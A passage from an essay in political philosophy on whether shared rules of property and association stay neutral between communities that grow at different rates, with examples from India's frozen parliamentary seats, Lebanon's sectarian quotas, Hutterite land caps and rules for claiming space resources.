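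That condition protects a community's size much better than its share of the total population. If a village keeps its members and customs for 500 years while its neighbours multiply a hundredfold, it has maintained itself and has no grounds for complaint under Rawls's test.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz distinguished two kinds of success for a way of life. Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality*, calls them popularity (how many people follow it) and realizability (how easily they can follow it). When a way of life's share of the population shrinks, its relative popularity falls, but it becomes harder to follow only if its members need something that depends on their share, such as votes or a newspaper in their own language.

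Kymlicka (1989), in *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality*, distinguishes neutral justification of rules from neutral consequences. A liberal state must be able to defend its rules without ranking ways of life, but it needn't ensure that all ways of life do equally well. Patten, following Kymlicka, notes that even ordinary freedoms have unequal results, since boring and unpopular ways of life find it harder to survive under free speech and association than they would if the law locked people into them. Similarly, a fair distribution of income makes life harder for people with expensive tastes. Few liberals think the state owes compensation in either case.

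Some critics think even the aims are biased. Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that Rawls's theory seems to assume that the best anyone can wish for is to follow his own path without interference. In *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good*, Rawls denies that his view is arbitrarily biased in favour of individualism, and Kymlicka argues that critics who make this charge misinterpret liberalism. A free-association framework partly meets the objection, since its communities may be as collective as their members like. But a member's right to leave still takes priority over the community's wish to stay together.

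### Equal treatment as a middle position

Patten finds neutrality of aim too lenient. Suppose legislators have no opinion on whether the majority's religion is true, but make it official because they expect this to increase citizens' respect for the government. They don't aim to promote the religion, yet most people would say the state has taken sides. Neutrality of effect is too strict, since almost every law fails it.

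Patten proposes neutrality of treatment, which means that a state's policies accommodate ways of life equally, whatever then happens to them. He imagines a philanthropist dividing money between two worthy projects. She could give both the same amount, or give each whatever will bring them closest to equal success. Patten wants the state to take the first approach, equalizing inputs rather than outcomes.

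In Patten's main example, a town opens a field to any team that signs up. Many residents want to play softball, but so few want to play cricket that they can never get a match together. The policy helps the softball players a great deal and the cricketers hardly at all, but it gives both the same rights. Patten thinks the town has treated both groups neutrally.

The cricketers resemble a slow-growing community, and a critic of free association can use their case as an objection. Patten considers the argument that a state that only treats people equally endorses whatever inequality follows, like someone who watches a bully beat up a weaker person and claims not to be taking sides. He replies that the alternative would require the town to raise cricket to softball's level or lower softball to cricket's, which he expects most people to find absurd. He thinks people who have their fair share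 of resources should take responsibility for what they choose to value, including the risk that few others will value it.

This defence depends on people having a fair share of resources. Patten acknowledges this when he concludes that his view depends on the theory that justice is about resources rather than success. Everyone agrees that a fair share of the field is equal access to the booking sheet, but communities that grow by taking up land disagree about what a fair share of land is. Patten also treats neutrality as a reason that other reasons can outweigh, so even a clear breach of neutrality wouldn't settle what the rules should be.

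Tahzib (2019) suggests that neutrality concerns consequences, justifications and intentions together. On that view, free association could be neutral in its intentions without being fully neutral.

### If nobody did anything wrong

The strongest defence of unequal growth is that it wrongs no one, whether or not the rules are neutral. When a couple has a sixth child, a neighbour reads a pamphlet and converts, or a farmer sells a field at a price that suits him and the buyer, none of them has done anything to the village over the hill. If no single birth, conversion or sale wrongs that village, then a million of them apparently don't either, even if they leave it with a thousandth of the land.

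Nozick's theory of property generalizes this idea. He holds that justice in holdings is historical: a distribution is just if it arose from a just starting point by just steps. One principle covers how people may acquire unowned things, a second covers how they may transfer what they own, and a third covers how to correct past breaches of the first two. He compares the process to logic, in which valid steps from true premises lead only to true conclusions. On this view, a community that owns 90% of the land may have bought it or stolen it, and nobody can tell which from the shares alone.

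Nozick also has a reason not to correct the result. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he thinks one person's gain can't make up for another's loss, because they have separate lives and no larger being experiences both. It would therefore be wrong to sacrifice some people for an attractive overall distribution, and stopping the couple, the convert or the farmer to keep every community's share steady would do that. The villagers' right not to have their land taken by force doesn't include a right to have other people remain few.

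Nozick also wouldn't need to regret the loss of variety. Bader points out that a diversity of communities matters in Nozick's account only because people's preferences differ. If everyone came to have the same preferences, a single kind of community would suit them all.

The argument establishes less than it may seem to, because an outcome can be bad even if it wrongs no one. Sometimes the people whose permissible choices produced it would have preferred to avoid it. Bostrom describes a million people who all want a way of life to survive into the distant future. Each knows that his own contribution would make almost no difference, so each spends his money on something else, and the way of life dies out. They would all have been better off if everyone had paid a little, but respect for property doesn't solve this free-rider problem.

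The argument also applies only to property with no injustice in its history, which would exclude much of the land that settlers acquired in the nineteenth century. Nozick admits that past injustice may call for redistribution, and that no one can use his theory to condemn a particular scheme of payments unless it's clear that no such injustice could justify it. Even if every later transfer was just, the result is just only if the first owners had a just claim, so the defence also needs an account of how anyone comes to own what nobody owned before.

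### Hayek and the plague

In *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), Hayek argues that people didn't design the rules of property, contract and honest dealing, and mostly didn't understand why they worked. In his account, the rules spread because the groups that followed them grew in wealth and numbers, partly by attracting outsiders, while other groups fell behind. He also observes that many founders of religions opposed property and the family, but that the religions that survived support both.

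Hayek uses this argument to explain how a civilization came to feed billions of people. A critic of free association might accept the argument and still be alarmed by it, because it implies that religions living under common rules grow or shrink according to how well they encourage saving and childbearing.

Bostrom argues that this kind of success doesn't show that the winners deserve to win. If a plague killed every mammal, he says, the germs would have proved fitter, but their victory wouldn't be a good thing.

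Hayek anticipated this reply. He denies that customs that survive are necessarily good, and remarks that cockroaches have also long survived without acquiring moral value. He makes only the conditional claim that if people abandoned these rules, many would become poor or die, because billions now depend on the wealth the rules produce.

That is a serious reason for keeping property and contract, but it gives little support to any particular balance between communities. Under free association, all the communities already trade and own property under the same rules. These rules can feed a large population, but that doesn't show it is best for the fastest-growing community to make up that population. Bostrom also observes that social institutions partly determine which types are fit. If a different community would have grown fastest under different rules, it is circular to justify the existing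 rules by the growth of the community that grew fastest under them.

### Four communities under four rules

The strongest criticism of the claim that common rules are neutral concerns resources that nobody owns yet. The rules must define what counts as a claim to these resources, and each definition rewards a different kind of growth.

Suppose four communities, each with 100 people, share a world with 1,000 unclaimed plots of land. A century later, the Growers have had large families and number 700, while the others still number 100 each. The Savers have $700,000 to spend on land, and the others have $100,000 each. The Pioneers have good boats and can reach 700 of the plots before anyone else, while each of the others can be first to 100. The Keepers still live as they did at the start.

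The table gives the number of plots each community would receive under four rules. The first divides the land equally among everyone alive. The second auctions it. The third gives each plot to whoever reaches it first. The fourth gives each founding community an equal allotment, whatever it has done since.

| Rule | Growers | Savers | Pioneers | Keepers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per head | 700 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
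| By market | 100 | 700 | 100 | 100 |
| By first arrival | 100 | 100 | 700 | 100 |
| By founding allotment | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |

Nobody uses force under any of these rules, and none of them names a community, so each could pass for neutral in its aim. But the choice of rule decides whether the Growers, the Savers, the Pioneers or no community ends up with most of the land.

A community that grew by recruiting would do as well as the Growers under the first rule. Nozick's framework combines the second and third rules, because people may claim empty land and then sell it. The Pioneers would start with most of the plots, and the Savers might then buy those plots. The Growers would have to earn or borrow the money to buy farms for their children.

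The Keepers don't come first under any of the rules, and only the founding allotment gives them more than 100 plots. If the communities divided a quarter of the land by each rule, the Keepers would still receive only 137.5 plots, while the Growers, Savers and Pioneers would receive 287.5 each, because three of the four rules reward getting ahead in something.

### Is any of these rules a neutral baseline?

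The founding allotment gives every community the same amount of land, but the communities are no longer the same size, so each Keeper would have 2.5 plots and each Grower about a third of a plot. Dividing the land per head gives each person one plot, but it gives the Growers seven times as much as any other community. In an auction, every dollar buys the same amount of land, and under first arrival, every landing counts the same. Each rule treats like cases alike once people have agreed whether to count persons, communities, dollars or landings.

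Patten's neutrality of treatment therefore gives no basis for choosing between them, because it requires equal inputs and the communities disagree about which input to equalize. Raz discusses the more general argument that whether someone has acted neutrally depends on the baseline, and that there may be no rational ground for preferring one baseline to another.

Counting communities also has a weakness, because a community can get more plots by splitting in two. If the Keepers had split the day before the founding, each of the five communities would have received 200 plots, and the two halves would have held 400 together. A framework that lets people form communities freely would need a date after which new communities get no allotment.

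Another way to look for a neutral rule is to imagine choosing one without knowing your place in the world, as in Rawls's theory of justice. Suppose each person choosing represents a community but doesn't know which one. Every rule gives a community 250 plots on average, but only the founding allotment guarantees 250, so cautious representatives would choose it.

Now suppose each chooser is one of the thousand people instead. Every division of 1,000 plots gives a person one plot on average. Under the founding allotment, she has a 70% chance of being a Grower with a third of a plot and a 30% chance of having 2.5 plots. Dividing the plots per head guarantees her one, so a cautious person would choose that. The device thus favours whichever unit it starts with, so we can't use it to decide whether the Growers' 700 people should count as 700 claims or as a single community's claim.

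None of this makes the four rules equally good. People may have excellent reasons to care more about persons than about communities, or to let those who work and save keep what they earn. Patten accepts that neutrality rests on values that aren't neutral, in his case giving people a fair chance to live by their own convictions. A defender of free association can also appeal to such values and argue for a rule on its merits. But then he has to justify to the Keepers the disadvantage that rule puts on their way of life, and he can't do that just by calling the rule neutral.

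### What the first claimant owes everyone else

Locke allowed people to claim unowned land by working it, provided that they left "enough, and as good" for others, a condition philosophers call the Lockean proviso. It is easy to meet where land is plentiful, but Nozick shows that a strict reading forbids all property once land can run out. Whoever took the last plot left the next person with nothing to claim, so the last claim was wrong. The claim before it therefore left no permissible claims for others, so it was wrong too, and the same reasoning rules out every earlier claim, including the first.

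Nozick's weaker version avoids this problem but still limits what owners may do. It compares people's position only with how they would fare if the resource had stayed unowned. The owner of the only water hole in a desert can't charge whatever he likes, even if he acquired it fairly and the other holes have since dried up, and no one may gain the same power by buying up every water hole. Similarly, a community that ended up owning nearly everything couldn't lawfully let its neighbours die of thirst.

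Nozick's proviso does much less to protect anyone's share. G. A. Cohen, in *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995), objects that Nozick compares private ownership with only one alternative, leaving the land unowned. In a simple version of Cohen's example, Ann and Ben each gather 10 units of food a year from land that nobody owns. Ann fences the land and organizes the work so well that it yields 30. She gives Ben 11 for his work and keeps 19. Ben has more than before, so by Nozick's test he has no complaint.

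But Ben might have fenced the land himself. If he could organize the work equally well, he would have 19 and Ann 11. Or they might have owned the land jointly from the start. Neither could then have fenced it without the other's consent, and they might have agreed on 15 each. Nozick measures Ben's 11 against 10 rather than against 15 or 19, and this baseline favours whoever moves first.

Nozick's baseline would be even lower for stars. A community that never builds a probe gets nothing from an unclaimed galaxy, so by his test it loses nothing when someone else takes the galaxy. Nozick also asked whether an astronaut who clears a patch of ground on Mars comes to own the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. Fast travellers gain far more if one landing secures a planet than if it secures a field, and the idea of mixing labour with land doesn't settle which it should be.

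Left-libertarians such as Hillel Steiner accept property and free exchange but hold that everyone has an equal claim to the value of natural resources. People who take more than their share would then owe compensation to those who take less. This would help the Keepers against the Pioneers. It would help them less against the Growers, because the value is divided per head and every birth adds a claimant. If 1,000 people shared the land equally, members of the other three communities would supply 30% of each additional Grower child's share.

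### People who were not there to agree

Adults who join a community can be said to accept its prospects, but their children inherit a way of life, a share of resources and a set of rules without having agreed to any of them. If the rules last for thousands of years, almost everyone who lives under them will have been born into them.

The US Supreme Court faced a small version of this problem in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), when it allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. The majority based its decision mainly on the parents' freedom of religion. Justice William Douglas, who dissented in part, argued that the court should also have asked the children, since they might want to become pianists or astronauts. Either ruling would have affected Amish growth, because more schooling might have lowered retention, while the exemption probably helped the Amish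 keep their young people.

People living now can also let a way of life disappear even though their descendants would have wanted it. Kymlicka considers tax credits for individuals who support the parts of their culture they think are worth preserving, which would keep options open without officials having to rank ways of life. But a community with more taxpayers could direct more of the money, so the credits might strengthen ways of life that were already growing.

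The hardest question about the four rules concerns children. Patten's defence of unequal results relies on people taking responsibility for what they value. That seems reasonable when a Grower couple with seven children asks the Keepers for land, but less so when one of the seven asks, since she chose neither her parents' values nor the number of her siblings. Under the founding allotment she has a seventh of the land that a Keeper's child has. Giving her an equal share would mean taking land from the Keepers and rewarding her parents' community for growing, while refusing would leave her poorer because of her parents' decisions.

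The philosopher Derek Parfit described a further complication, the non-identity problem, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Different rules would have led people to have different children, or none. If the founding allotment had persuaded this girl's parents to stop at two children, she might never have been born. So as long as her life is worth living, she can hardly claim that growing up in a large family has left her worse off. But that answers only a complaint against her parents. She can still point to a neighbour of her own age with seven times as much land and ask what either of them did to deserve the difference.

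## Would fixed shares or limits on growth solve the problem?

If some communities gain share because the common rules don't offset differences in growth, people could change those rules. They could give each community a permanent share of land or votes, limit each community's size, tax the fastest-growing ones, or reserve places for slow-growing ones.

### Permanent shares

Suppose two communities of 100 people share 200 plots of land, one plot per person. One community doubles to 200 people while the other stays at 100. If the rules keep dividing the land equally per person, everyone ends up with two thirds of a plot, and the slower-growing community has given up a third of its land to make room for its neighbour's children. If each community instead keeps 100 plots permanently, members of the faster-growing one get half a plot each, while members of the other still have a whole plot.

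Under a fixed share, a community that grows therefore has less for each of its own members and takes nothing from other communities, so nobody has to forbid births or conversions. The proposal to divide one person's vote among her copies works the same way.

Fixed shares last only if communities can't sell them, since otherwise patient savers would gradually buy them up. But a ban on sales would also prevent a community that needs little from trading distant stars for something it wants more.

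Fixed shares also reward communities for shrinking. If the Shakers had received a permanent share of America's farmland when they had 5,000 members, two members and a novice would hold that entire share today. That much land would attract people with little commitment to celibacy and give the remaining Shakers a reason to turn them away.

### India's frozen seats

The largest real example of fixed shares is the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's parliament. India's constitution gives each state seats in proportion to its population and calls for an adjustment after every census. In 1976 Indira Gandhi's government suspended the adjustment so that states that had lowered their birth rates would not lose seats. Each state kept the share it had under the 1971 census (Tillin, Vaishnav and Robaina, *Delimitation After Defeat*, 2026). The suspension was due to end after the 2001 census, but parliament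 extended it until the first census after 2026.

Since 1971 the population has grown by about 215% in Bihar, in the north, and by 70% in Kerala, in the south. According to Hindustan Times' *What will 2051 look like in terms of population?*, the Hindi-speaking states had 1.64 times as many people as the southern states in 1971 and 2.17 times as many in 2011. Official projections put the ratio at 2.63 by 2036. The Hindi-speaking states have only about 1.7 times as many seats, so by 2036 a southerner would have roughly 1.5 times as much representation as a northerner.

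The freeze has protected the south's share of seats. Tillin and colleagues estimate that if the house stayed the same size and seats followed projected 2026 populations, Kerala, Tamil Nadu and Andhra Pradesh would together lose 21 of their 84 seats, while Bihar, Uttar Pradesh and Rajasthan would gain 26. The freeze has increasingly frustrated northern states, where each vote counts for less. Southern leaders reply that their states produce a disproportionate share of India's output and help pay for transfers to the north.

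In April 2026 the government tried to end the freeze and enlarge the house. Ministers promised that no state's share would fall, but the bill didn't guarantee this. It failed to win the two-thirds majority it needed. A revised bill gives every state 50% more seats and keeps the 1971 shares until 2051. The New Indian Express' *Delimitation Bill* reports that the Lok Sabha passed it by 363 votes to 166. The upper house passed it on 3 December by 177 to 65, according to The Asian Age's *Rajya Sabha Clears Delimitation Bill With 177–65 Vote*. The DMK, a Tamil Nadu party that had led the opposition to the April bill, voted for the revised one. At least 14 of the 28 state legislatures must still ratify the amendment before the president can sign it, according to DNA India's *Delimitation and women's reservation bills head to Rajya Sabha*.

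If the freeze on states' seat shares is extended again, it will last 75 years instead of the planned 25. Each extension has made the next more likely, because the states that benefit have more to lose each time. Returning to population shares would have moved 19 seats between states based on the 2001 figures, and would move 36 based on the 2026 projections.

The freeze also removes a reason for states to compete over birth rates. Mohan (2025) reports in *Southern states reject population formula, seek GDP-based representation* that in March 2025, when southern states expected to lose seats, the chief minister of Andhra Pradesh was urging young couples to have more children. The chief minister of Telangana instead asked for the five southern states to have 33% of the seats rather than 24%, to match their contribution to the economy.

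A milder rule would protect the amount each community already has but let its share of the total change. After the 1971 census, India enlarged its lower house so that growing states could gain seats without any state losing one. Tillin and colleagues discuss doing this again, which would leave Kerala with the same number of members but a smaller share of the seats.

### Lebanon's sectarian shares

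Lebanon fixed shares of political power by religion. A 1932 census found that Christians made up slightly more than half of the population. When the country became independent in 1943, its leaders agreed that the president would be a Maronite Christian, the prime minister a Sunni Muslim and the speaker of parliament a Shia Muslim. Christians received six seats in parliament for every five for Muslims.

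By the 1970s Muslims were probably the majority, mainly because they had more children. Nobody could be certain, because no government had held another census, which would have threatened the arrangement, and none has held one since.

The shares gave Christians lasting control of the presidency and guaranteed each large sect a place in government. They angered many Muslims, especially the Shia, who were growing fastest but held the least powerful of the three posts. Civil war broke out in 1975, lasted 15 years and killed roughly 150,000 people. The demand for a new division of power was one of the causes, but armed Palestinian groups and foreign intervention also contributed heavily, so the war doesn't prove that fixed shares lead to violence.

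The Taif Agreement of 1989, which helped end the war, gave Christians and Muslims equal numbers of seats and moved power from the president to the cabinet. It also called for phasing out sectarian shares, which Lebanon has not done. Most estimates now put Christians at about a third of the population, but they still have half the seats.

India allots shares by place and Lebanon by religion, so it is easier for people to change their representation in India. Someone who moves from Bihar to Kerala gains the extra representation that Keralites have, whereas a Lebanese Muslim would have to become a Christian to make a similar gain. Shares in a free-association framework would be less rigid than Lebanon's if joining a community were as easy as moving house, but many communities require more of newcomers.

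### Limits on numbers and land

A cap lets a community grow freely up to a certain size. A cap on population is more intrusive than a cap on land, because a community at its limit would have to prevent births, refuse converts or expel people. A cap on land is also easier to enforce. Once a community reaches it, the cap works much like a fixed share, because new members have to fit into the same territory.

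Either kind of cap requires someone to decide what counts as one community. If no community may exceed 10% of the population, a sect that reaches the limit can found another with the same beliefs, and ten such communities could take in everyone without breaking the rule. To prevent this, an authority would have to inspect communities' beliefs and judge which communities are the same. Nozick's central authority has no mandate to inspect beliefs.

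From 1947, a law in the Canadian province of Alberta limited new Hutterite colonies to 6,400 acres and required them to be at least 40 miles from existing ones. The Hutterites kept founding colonies, many of them in neighbouring Saskatchewan and Montana, where the law didn't apply. Alberta repealed the law in 1973, soon after adopting a bill of rights.

### A tax that holds shares steady

Suppose a fast community owns a share s of all wealth and grows at rate a, while everyone else grows at rate b. The fast community keeps the same share only if it grows at the average rate, so a tax must take whatever it gains beyond that and give it to the others. As a fraction of total wealth, the yearly transfer is

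transfer = s(1 − s)(a − b)

This is also the formula for how fast the community's share would rise without the tax. If two communities each own half of total wealth and grow at 3% and 0.5% a year, the transfer is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.025, or 0.625% of total wealth a year. After the transfer, both communities grow by 1.75% a year.

| Fast community's share | Transfer, as a share of all wealth | Transfer, as a share of the fast community's yearly growth |
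|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.025% | 83% |
| 10% | 0.225% | 75% |
| 50% | 0.625% | 42% |
| 90% | 0.225% | 8% |

The tax is hardest on small communities. A new sect with 1% of all wealth would have to hand over five sixths of its gains each year, although it threatens nobody yet. If the authority waits until the sect owns 90%, the tax takes only a twelfth of those gains, but by then the tax can only preserve a very unequal division.

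A government could aim only to slow the shift. A tax that halved the gap in growth rates would double the time any given change takes.

People would also respond to the transfers. If the slower-growing community saved less because it could count on the money, and its own growth fell from 0.5% to zero, the transfer needed to keep the halves equal would rise to 0.75%. A tax can equalize wealth directly, but it can change the communities' relative populations only by influencing how many children people have or which community they join.

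### Reserved places

A reserve protects the amount of resources a community has, but the community's share of the total can still fall as others grow without limit outside the reserve. This suits resource-satiable values but does little for resource-insatiable ones. A reserve also depends on neighbours continuing to respect it. For example, treaties had set aside much of the land that Native Americans lost after 1887.

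People can also reserve places for communities that aren't ready to use them. Satellites about 36,000 km above the equator stay over the same spot on Earth, and they interfere with each other if too many use the same frequencies from nearby positions. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, mostly gives priority to whoever files a claim first, if they put a satellite there within seven years. In the 1970s, poorer countries objected that the best positions would be gone before they could afford to launch anything. In 1976, several countries on the equator claimed sovereignty over the orbit above their territory, but the leading space powers rejected this.

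In 1988, the ITU's members compromised by reserving a position for every member in certain frequency bands, whether or not it owned a satellite. Countries with space programmes had objected that empty positions would waste a scarce resource, and many have stayed empty. The plan is still in force and guarantees latecomers a place, but it covers only some bands. The first-come rules apply to most satellites, including the thousands that companies have recently launched into low orbits, and early arrivals have taken most of what is not reserved.

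### Why a local rule may not last

The Hutterites got around Alberta's limits by crossing a border. As described earlier, Bostrom worries that if a power restrains its own fastest growers, rivals beyond its borders will outgrow it.

An example using the tax shows roughly how quickly this could happen. Suppose two equally rich countries are each divided evenly between a community that grows by 3% a year and one that grows by 0.5%. The first country uses the tax, which wastes nothing, to keep the halves equal, so it grows by 1.75% a year indefinitely. The second has no such tax. It also grows by 1.75% at first, but its growth rate climbs towards 3% as the fast community comes to own more of it. The second country is nearly twice as rich as the first after 100 years, and about six times as rich after 200.

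Since Bostrom thinks only a singleton could escape this competition, he asks how a singleton might deal with the uploads who outsource parts of their minds. Banning outsourcing would make much work less efficient. He would rather tax it and subsidize minds of the kind he wants to preserve, enough for them to thrive. Outsourcing would then continue where it brought the greatest returns.

The singleton would only have to restrain competitors that reduced the resources available to the minds it was protecting. For communities, this suggests taxing one that claims empty land before others can, but not one that grows rich through its own work.

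A singleton could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance, a dictatorship, or a moral code so widely shared that people enforce it themselves. Bostrom thinks it could leave most people's lives alone. But it would have to stop anything within its borders that might eventually overturn its constitution, and it might have to delay settling space until it could make sure settlers would keep obeying its laws.

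### Three ways to escape competition

Assadi names three conditions under which people might avoid a future that competition imposes and almost nobody would have chosen. A world government could ban practices that people dislike but that give a competitive advantage. Strong coordination could let separate powers agree not to use them. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each community could ignore the pressure to compete.

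Assadi finds it hard to see how people could choose their future without a world government, coordination or strong defence, so one way to estimate the risk is to estimate the chance that all three are missing. Suppose someone gives a world government a 50% chance, coordination a 50% chance if there is no world government, and strong defence a 50% chance if there is neither. The chance that all three are missing is then one in eight. To get it below 1%, they would have to put each of the three chances at nearly 80%. Assadi argues only that nobody can dismiss the risk without being confident about several uncertain things, and he doesn't defend any particular numbers.

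The first two conditions largely overlap with Bostrom's singleton, since Bostrom counts an alliance that can enforce its rules as a singleton. They differ over defence. If nobody can take what a community has, it can live as it likes behind its borders while others outgrow it. Secure borders protect what it already has, but not its share of anything still unclaimed.

Even a world government might not remove outside competitors permanently. Assadi credits the researcher Lukas Finnveden with pointing out that the problem returns whenever civilizations from different planets meet.

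### Rules for space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans countries from claiming the Moon or any other celestial body, whether by declaring sovereignty, occupying it or any other means. More than 110 countries have joined, and none has claimed territory on another world. The treaty's rules on private business are less clear. Since 2015 American law has let citizens own what they extract from asteroids and other bodies, which some governments regard as a way around the ban. Any country can leave the treaty with a year's notice.

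The treaty also doesn't divide anything up. Settlers can use a star's energy without owning the star, and in Hanson's model of the race for space, nobody can enforce ownership. Unless some authority limits use, a ban on ownership leaves the stars to whoever arrives first.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests several limits on the use of space resources. Countries could ban large-scale extraction or require many governments to approve it first. These limits could take effect only once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. New space laws could also require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system or claims resources there.

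According to the essay, such a clause would probably meet little resistance today. Governments hardly discuss the subject, presumably because they think rapid expansion into space is extremely unlikely in the next few decades. But the Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. A country or company that captured much of that energy first could outgrow all the others without using force, and would then have little reason to agree to limits.

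The essay recommends that new institutions lapse unless people renew them, so that a poor decision isn't fixed forever. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should expire after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Negotiations over permanent agreements started after five years and took another four.

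Giving founding shares an expiry date would partly answer the complaint that they freeze an arbitrary moment, since nothing made 1932 or 1971 fairer than other years. But India's freeze has always had an expiry date, and the states that benefit from it have twice helped to postpone the change. Shares of stars may be impossible to reallocate, because nobody could take back a galaxy from settlers who were already out of reach.

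### When growth is a duty

The Hutterites have traditionally seen a large family as a sign of God's blessing, and many churches believe they must preach to everyone. A cap on births or converts would forbid such people to do what their faith asks of them, and a tax would charge them for it. A fixed share would leave them free to do it, but each new child or convert would make the community's other members poorer. So these rules aren't neutral in effect either. Of the three, a fixed share interferes least with how people live.

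Defenders of limits can reply that someone has to bear the burden, and unrestricted growth puts it on communities that don't want to grow. This is a reasonable argument, but those who make it can no longer claim that the rules are neutral between ways of life.

Whoever enforces the limits also needs a census, a way to collect the tax, and the power to decide what counts as a community. Officials could use these to favour their friends. India's 2026 amendment fixes each state's share of seats, yet its opponents fear that the ruling party will redraw the constituencies within states to its own advantage. The danger would be much greater on a world scale. Bostrom acknowledges that creating a singleton could increase the risk of a permanent, global oppressive regime. In Nozick's framework, people's main protection against a bad community is that they can leave it, but nobody could leave a government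 that ruled everywhere.
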